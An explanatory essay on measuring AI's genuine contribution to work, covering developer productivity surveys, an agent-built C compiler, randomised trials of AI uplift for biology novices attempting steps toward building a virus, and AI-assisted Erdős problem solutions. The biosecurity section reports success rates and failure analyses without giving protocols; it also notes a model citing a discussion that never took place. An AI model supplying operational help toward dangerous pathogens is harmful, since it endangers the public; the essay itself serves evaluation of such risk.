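Even the full list may give the wrong answer, because she might never have spent 20 hours on either of the big tasks without AI, just as the car buyer would never have searched for five minutes. In that case, she spends 4 more hours working with AI than she would have without it, and produces two pieces of work that would not otherwise have existed. A trial that times the same task with and without AI cannot measure this. Some of METR's developers said they took on different kinds of work once they had agents, so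 METR warns that differences in time may not match differences in value.

METR is considering several other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical employees said that AI made them roughly twice as valuable to their organizations, according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. After the 2025 trial, it is hard to rely much on the exact figure.

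### Asking people what they would have done

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they used Claude for would not have been done without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand. Many were small fixes to long-standing annoyances. When Anthropic classified its usage records, such fixes made up 8.6% of the tasks.

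The figure is approximate because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers, in 20-point bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The average presumably uses the midpoint of each band, so a person who thought the true share was zero would have counted as 10%. In that case, the same answers fit any true average from 17% to 37%.

The bigger weakness is that nobody can observe what they would have done without AI. An engineer who builds a dashboard in an hour may sincerely believe that it would never have existed, when a colleague would have built a cruder one six months later. The developers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected tasks they had just finished, which is much easier to judge. Anthropic's staff also had reasons to answer generously, since they gave their names and worked for the company that makes Claude. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, too.

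The question also does not separate work that people could not do from work that they did not think worth doing. Most engineers could write a dashboard in an afternoon. If none of them ever did, they probably did not think it was worth the time. The dashboard still counts as new to the user, because it would have taken more time than anyone was willing to give it, but its value is probably modest. Increasing the number of projects by a quarter therefore may not increase their total value by as much.

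In other cases people lacked the skill. One backend engineer used Claude to build a complex user interface, and said they could not have done it themselves, certainly not on time. The designers were surprised to learn who had made it. This is a clearer example of a user gaining a new ability, but it may not belong in the 27%, because the question on the form was about work that *no one* would have done, and a specialist colleague might have built the interface instead.

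A better test would give AI to some teams but not others for several months, then compare what each team built with the plans it had written beforehand. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but expects that even fewer would agree to take part.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's figures from 2026 come from records of its code rather than memory. In the second quarter, the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the shared version of a program) eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

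The eightfold increase in code is a huge change in how Anthropic produces software, but eight times as much code could mean eight programs in place of one, one program with far more tests, or the same functions written over and over. Staff seem to discount the figure. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI. The Decoder also describes the real gain in productivity as unclear. To find out whether the company would have written the same programs more slowly without Claude, someone has to look at particular programs rather than count lines.

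### A C compiler for $20,000

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's newest model at the time. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. C is a programming language from the 1970s, and most of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on phones and servers, is written in it.

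Carlini specified some features of the design and then mostly left the agents alone. Each one repeatedly picked a problem, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, fixed it, ran the tests and merged the result. Some had special jobs; one looked for duplicated code, because models often rewrite functions that a project already has.

This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass. It broke down on the Linux kernel, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a free C compiler that programmers have used for decades. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, and further rounds could narrow it down. Each agent could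 then work on a different bug.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Using the model cost just under $20,000, which doesn't include Carlini's own work on the tests or the years that other people had put into GCC and the public test suites.

The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust, a much newer language than C. It could build several widely used databases, the video game *Doom*, and a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it failed on some other projects, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. It also had to call GCC to compile the code for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that step was over 60 kilobytes and the limit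 is 32.

Compilers are also among the best-documented programs. The source code of GCC and several rivals is public, and students learn to write simple compilers from textbooks. The agents had no internet access while they worked, but Claude had almost certainly seen a lot of compiler code in training.

So the agents did not discover how to compile C, but they were not necessarily reproducing an existing compiler either. GCC is written mostly in C and C++, so a compiler in Rust could be a translation of it but not a copy. Stronger evidence comes from earlier models in the Claude 4 series, to which Carlini had given the same project. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Those models had presumably seen much the same public code, so the improvement seems to be in the ability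 to turn that knowledge into 100,000 lines that work together. The PC step fits this explanation too, since the agents failed at it even though GCC's solution was public.

Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Lattner saw AI coding as the automation of implementation, which makes design and judgment more important. That description fits this project, where AI mainly reduced the work needed to implement old ideas.

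Which of the three kinds of gain the compiler represents depends on who wanted it and why. Someone who only needs to compile C gained nothing, because GCC is free, better and takes minutes to install. A company with a team of compiler engineers and a year could have written a new one in Rust without AI, so its gain is a cost saving. One person with two weeks and $20,000 could not have written it without AI. Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what he would have spent writing the compiler himself, let alone with a team. For someone in that position, the compiler counts as new to the user, which seems the best classification of the project as Carlini ran it.

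The compiler is not new to the world in any interesting sense. Nobody had that exact program before, but people had known for decades how to write one that could build Linux.

This verdict would change if there had already been an unfinished C compiler in Rust that one programmer could have completed in two weeks. Even Carlini's gain would then be only a cost saving. If the agents had translated an existing compiler line by line, the result would still be new to the user, because translating that much code by hand would take one person far longer than two weeks. But it would be much weaker evidence of what the agents could do without an existing compiler to follow.

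The compiler would count as new to the world only if it contained something that specialists did not know how to do. A new optimization method that made programs run faster than GCC's best output would qualify. A compiler for a newly invented language would not qualify by itself, because compiler engineers write compilers for new languages all the time. It would still be a harder test of the agents than C was, since they would have no GCC to check against and no ready-made test suite.

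## Novices in biology: two trials against internet-only groups

Anthropic's engineers could only guess what they would have built without Claude. Two trials in 2025 instead compared biology novices who used language models with novices who had only the internet. In one, which used written and computer-based problems, the novices with models did several times better. In the other, which took place in a working laboratory, models made no clear difference to how many people finished.

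Researchers do this kind of study in biology because they worry that a chatbot might enable someone with no training to make a dangerous virus. The laboratory trial used safe stand-ins for that work.

### Why the comparison group has the web

A novice without a chatbot can still read papers and online textbooks and watch videos of experiments, so a fair comparison group needs access to all of these. Suppose novices answer 2% of a set of questions correctly with no help, 20% with a search engine, and 25% with a search engine and a model. The model adds 5 percentage points beyond what public sources provide. A trial whose comparison group had no resources would measure a gain of 23 points, but 18 of those would be due to the web.

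An internet-only group takes some effort to arrange, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had its comparison group search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. Four of its 76 internet-only participants still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

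The rules for the internet-only group also affect the result. Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging, so that participants couldn't ask a biologist what to do. But a novice outside a trial can write to a stranger who knows the answer, and a chatbot may partly replace that kind of help. If so, some of the benefit attributed to the model is help the novice could have got by email. Allowing forum posts and email in both groups would avoid this problem while keeping the model as the only difference between them.

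### Written and computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, recruited 57 novices in two cohorts. One cohort was ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy. Over two months they answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did a single long task, either with models or without, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

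The problems came from eight existing sets, ranging from questions about why an experiment had failed to programming tasks that needed some biology. Novices did better with models than without on seven of the eight sets. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87).

The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of correct answers. The internet-only group got roughly 5% of answers right, which means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. (The paper's own adjusted figure is just over 17%.) The novices with models therefore got about three and a half times as many answers right, but still got more than 80% wrong.

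More time on the web did not seem to close the gap. Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals, and on most sets the scores of people with models kept improving while the internet-only scores barely changed. For these people and time limits, the models mostly gave users abilities they did not have with the internet alone, since the internet-only group was not slowly approaching the same answers.

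Models failed to help on only one set, a long virology problem based on a published paper that the researchers gave to every participant. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper left participants with a reading task instead of a literature search. If they are right, a good part of the models' value on the other sets came from making existing knowledge easier to find. However, this result is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, and some models refused to help.

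Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of troubleshooting questions, the internet-only novices scored 5%, the experts 22% and the novices with models 28%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10%, 31% and 41%. In molecular biology, the experts scored higher than the novices with models, 33% to 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, possibly less than the novices had, so the comparison may slightly favor the novices.

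Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology test, about twice the score of novices using models, and 61% on another set where those novices scored 42%. Many novices would have done better to paste in the question and copy the answer. But 83% of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. The novices often lacked the knowledge to tell which answers to change.

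The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some of this lead may come from contamination rather than from people and models achieving more together, because a few participants found the test's questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the test early for that reason.

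Six of the eight sets were written or multiple-choice, and only ten people worked on those. The overall gain is so large that it is unlikely to be due to who took part, but the exact figure could easily differ with another ten people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of lab work. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned 77 people to use the web plus models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the web alone. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

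The five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

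| Task | Web and models | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. If models had no effect, a gap that large in their favor would occur about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this gap passed the threshold. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. Models saved time for people who would have succeeded anyway, and gave the extra people who succeeded within the eight weeks an ability that was new to them.

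Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few quick starters can put a group ahead on a whole series of steps. The result still suggests that models helped people get started, which is often where novices give up.

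### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the main result could easily have gone the other way. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher success rate, 6.5% against 5.3%. The actual rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an uncertainty range from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

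Success rates on the individual tasks tend to favor the group with models. If success on each core task were independent of success on the others, about 2.0% of the group with models and 1.2% of the internet-only group would have completed all three. Many more people did, partly because only those who had managed to grow cells could attempt the virus task. Which group had the higher completion rate then depended on a few people.

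The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they got, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% probability that they help at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that language models likely give a modest benefit, may give none, and do not give a very large one.

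Specialists had expected a large benefit. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

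A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was limited by a task that was too easy. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology lab, tried to get bacteria to make a particular protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 and the web succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the web. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, although its account of who passed adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which further weakens the comparison.

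Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos conclude that almost nobody in the comparison group should be able to finish a good test, because otherwise there is little room for a model to help. Active Site's trial met that standard, but it also shows that a very hard task only reveals uplift if the models help a fair number of people finish. The Los Alamos team's other recommendation, to record in detail where people get stuck and worry less about statistical significance, looks better in hindsight.

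### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

The two main trials used models of the same generation, so progress in models doesn't explain the difference between their results. The difference is also smaller than a comparison of 4.16 with no effect would suggest. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, the range in the computer-based study means that models multiplied correct answers by between 2.4 and 5.3. In the laboratory, the range for a typical task was 0.74 to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly. They also measure different things, since the computer-based study counts answers to separate questions, while a laboratory task fails if any step goes wrong. The gap is probably still real. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 survey of the field, similarly suggests that models may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

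Hands-on skill is the obvious explanation. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, evidently because watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

However, the pattern across tasks does not fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group managed it, and models seemed to help most on this task. Models did not help novices complete DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in planning that a person can do at a desk.

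Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They point to the thousands of students, some still in high school, who learn basic lab work every year. Most of those students have teachers, so they are imperfect evidence of what people can learn unsupervised. The trial's figure of 55% supports the paper's view better because it comes from novices with no teacher.

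A robot can also do some of the handling. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes one of the eight problem sets in the Scale AI study, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions with which a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA. This shows that a model's text can work in a real laboratory when a robot does the handling, though it doesn't help a novice who has no robot.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They clearly did in the computer-based study, where the models often scored higher alone than participants did with their help. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images and might have spotted a problem on a plate. In an essay for METR, a researcher who helped run the trial notes that it measured a combination of what the models could do and how well people could use them. Many people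 may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use models well, and better software built around a model can take months to appear.

The usage records give this explanation little support. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more images. These results aren't decisive, because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. But as they gained experience between the second week and the eighth, people with models also became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

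They may have been losing trust in the models for good reason. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Before its pilot, the Los Alamos team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

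The best evidence about such errors comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND. It used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the group with models to find where the DNA assembly task had gone wrong. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices depended only on information they could read on a screen.

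Sixty of the 77 participants requested materials, and 12 completed the task. The notebooks show that 27 people used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their final attempt, and four more used the right combination with the wrong method. So 31 people went wrong in planning. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, and at most 17 went wrong in execution. The original analysis had counted 56 requests as correct, which implied a success rate of 21% and 44 failures in execution, but many of those requests included other pieces of DNA along with the right ones.

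The 41% is probably too high an estimate of what the other 31 would have achieved with a good plan, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the lab. The models also may not have caused all the planning errors. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were about equally likely to request the correct ones.

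For DNA assembly, the models' errors seem to matter more than a lack of hands-on skill. These errors are hard to separate from poor use of the models, because Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled vague or incomplete questions badly, and those are the kind novices ask. A person who knew what to include might have got the right answer from the same model. The reanalysis doesn't explain why so few people produced the virus or measured RNA, and hands-on skill could still be the main obstacle there.

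### What newer models might change

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions much better. Such improvements could have changed the result. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 participants would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. Even a figure well below 32% would be clearly higher than the internet-only group's 18%.

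Scores on written tests have also risen. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human involvement. The novices who had used 2025 models scored 28%.

The newest models still fail fairly often on harder planning problems. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether a model can produce a complete, usable plan for assembling DNA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol, and 14 of the 50 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts each. The failures seldom came from missing basic knowledge. A typical failed plan was well reasoned and confidently written, but it contained a mistake that only someone who already knew the experiment's requirements would notice, so a novice could not tell it from a good plan.

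Real lab work may be messier than any of these tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. According to OpenAI, earlier tests relied on images and charts selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

This evidence does not replace another trial with people at the bench, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters answered after the disappointing 2025 result but before the reanalysis showed how many people had failed at planning, so their forecasts may well be too low.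 But better plans for DNA assembly would not help someone who then fails to produce the virus.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. The METR essay notes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker written tests are still accurate. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. Finding people who can run such a trial well is apparently harder than funding it.

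### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics of the laboratory trial think it tested the wrong people. Someone with training in biology knows what to ask, can recognize a bad answer, and may lack only one or two skills needed for a project. On this view, experts will benefit from a better model long before novices do, so a trial of novices will reveal the danger too late. Some people who have tried to use biological weapons did have scientific training, including members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

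The findings on flawed plans support this argument. A plan with one hidden mistake may be useless to a novice, but an experienced biologist could correct the mistake in a minute and save days of work. The same model could therefore show no uplift in a trial with novices and a lot in a trial with experienced biologists.

Studying novices is still reasonable. Experts are few, and the model only saves time for the many who could already do the work. Novices are far more numerous, so a small rise in their success rate could add more capable people than a large rise among experts. Novices are also better for testing whether a model can supply missing knowledge, because they have little of their own.

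Even for experienced researchers, AI seems to help less with experiments than with answering questions. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Scientific American, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. These researchers already know how to do experiments, so the novices' inexperience can't be the whole reason the laboratory trial found so little benefit.

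Trials are harder to run with experts, who are difficult to recruit and differ so widely in what they know that two randomly chosen groups may be badly matched unless they are large. One remedy is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the two results, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices. Half would start with the model and half without, so that practice on the first task did not favor either condition. Choosing the task is the more difficult problem. The novices in Active Site's trial attempted things that biologists do routinely, so the researchers could define success in advance. The METR essay points out that this is much harder to do for research that nobody has done before, which is where an expert would have the most to gain.

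## Erdős problems: finding old proofs and producing new ones

Success is easier to define for open problems in mathematics than in most research, because someone has already written down the question and an expert or a computer can check a proposed proof. It is harder to find out whether anyone had already answered the question.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered his problems through papers and letters, often with cash prizes from $10 to thousands of dollars. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, where he marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the label roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding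 one. Mehtaab Sawhney, a contributor to that paper, spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student and eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Such cases were common before language models became involved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

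### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems listed as open. The model had actually found solutions to them that other people had already published.

The search began when Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339 and it found an existing solution on the first try. Erdős had posed the problem in a 100-page paper that has been cited about 700 times, so checking every later paper by hand would have taken a very long time. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search the internet for solutions to every problem listed as open. Besides the ten solutions, it found significant partial results on ten other problems.

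Some of the papers were hard to recognize as solutions. Problem 515 concerns integrals of a certain family of functions. A 1984 paper settles it by proving a more general result, but uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a side remark in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

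For problem 750, GPT-5 also had to take a small mathematical step. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. The problem asks for a particular kind of infinite graph in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which nearly all of any m points split into two groups, with no edges inside either group. The larger group must contain nearly half the points, which gives a partial answer to Erdős's question. GPT-5 made this easy deduction without being prompted to, and an ordinary search engine could not have made it.

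The ten solutions already existed, but the users hadn't known about them. Finding them was still useful, since mathematicians can now avoid spending months on those questions. The project also helped produce one new result. GPT-5 suggested an idea for problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke combined it with earlier suggestions from three of the website's users to settle the problem.

### The first proof with no known precedent

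On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which concerns factorials (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). The question is how much a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with some conditions to exclude easy cases. Sothanaphan (2026) explains the proof and how it came about in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

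The proof turns the question into one about the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p divides this number as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, there are 20 ways to choose 3 objects from 6. In base 2, 3 is written 11, and adding 11 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides 20 exactly twice. The proof shows by counting that some m gives plenty of carries for every small prime at once. It also shows that this m can be chosen so that none of the next few numbers after it is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes.

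The first version, on January 4, 2026, answered only one reading of a vaguely worded problem, and the website's users judged it a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument would extend to the reading the users had agreed on. The argument did extend, and by January 6 Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, had produced a proof in Lean.

A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one for problem 728 and found none. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the result seemed to be new, although others had proved similar results by similar methods. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had shown that, for any fixed k, n + k divides the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n for almost every n. The new proof covered a whole block of k numbers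 and let k grow with n.

When the website's users asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied that changing his own argument should give a similar result, and by the end of January he had written it up. So the result was probably new to the world, but the right specialist could probably have proved it fairly easily. Pomerance did, however, have the advantage of knowing what to aim for. AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401 that month, but small changes to the argument for 728 settle both, so the three solutions amount to about one new argument.

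### From 700 obscure problems to a famous one

Later in January, a team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026). The team ran Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, used AI to screen the answers, and had human experts evaluate those that remained. The study addressed 13 problems. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. (Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine existing ones.) Finding out whether a solution already existed took the researchers more work than checking that a proof was correct. Many correct proofs were worthless because they answered a misreading of the question.

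An earlier solution can also be somewhere researchers would not normally look. AI appeared to have solved problem 397 that winter, until someone found the solution in a 2012 mathematics contest.

In May 2026, Barreto and Price published a solution to problem 1196 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Price, who had dropped out of college, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from chatbots. He has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each one, repeats this until the proof seems sound, and then relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who can judge it.

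Up to this point, most of the new results had come from students and hobbyists using public models, which surprised Bloom. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

Mathematicians quickly found other uses for the approach. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of real numbers can grow. A forgotten paper containing the proof could have led to the same work, but nobody has found one.

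### Tao's register

Tao started a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which was the source of Scientific American's figure of about 100 solved problems. It is no longer updated, and its latest data are from June 30, 2026. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao coauthored, counted the problems in each category:

| Category | Problems | What it covers |
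|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, comparable literature found afterward |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI searches for earlier or related work |
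| Formalization | 184 | Existing results put into a form a computer can check |

The first two rows give a rough idea of how often seemingly new results turn out not to be new. In about 81 cases, an AI system produced a result largely by itself and nobody knew of comparable work at the time. People later found comparable work for 24 of them, or about 30%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because further searches can move a problem from the first row to the second, and people had had little time to check the most recent entries.

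These counts don't show how many problems AI solved. A problem can appear in several categories, and the register includes partial, incorrect and unverified results along with complete solutions. It also leaves out most failed attempts. But literature search clearly accounts for only part of what AI contributed, even if many of the 57 standalone results turn out to have precedents.

### How a literature audit works

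A literature audit is a search for earlier solutions to a problem that someone has apparently just solved. The auditor first has to settle exactly how the problem should be read, since an old paper may solve it under one reading but not another. Auditors traditionally follow chains of citations from the paper that posed the problem, or search for words that a solution might contain. The problem numbers on Bloom's website don't help find older papers, which were written before the numbers existed.

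A language model makes the search much easier because the auditor can enter the statement itself and ask for any theorem that implies it. The auditor must then check the implication. For example, the 1984 paper on problem 515 is about subharmonic functions, and some definitions of that term would exclude the functions in Erdős's question. Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely, with GPT-5's help, to confirm that its definition was broad enough. Auditors can also ask specialists, as the website's users did with Pomerance.

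Bloom, Tao and others now also post failed searches on the website. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that an earlier solution exists, and a careful search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. After one failed search, the chance of an earlier solution falls to about 8%. After a second, independent failed search, it falls to about 2%.

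Real searches are seldom independent, though. Both searches will probably miss a proof written in unfamiliar vocabulary or published in a journal that nobody has scanned. There is also no complete list of what mathematicians have proved, so no number of failed searches can rule out an existing proof. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one after an audit found its answer in the literature.

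An audit can miss an earlier proof even when the model has probably seen it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model first made several false arguments, one citing an online discussion that never took place, and then gave an elegant and correct proof of half the answer. Guruswami and Gopalan completed the other half and were excited to have a new theorem. They then learned that a short paper by Noga Alon already contained the result, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's. GPT-5 Pro found the paper when they asked it, in a new conversation, what was known about the question.

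Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognizing its source. The false starts had made it look as if the model was working out the proof itself. But an earlier proof doesn't always mean that a model copied it, because mathematicians often rediscover each other's results. Some of the 24 results in the second row of Tao's register may be rediscoveries too.

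### Tao's criticisms of the evidence

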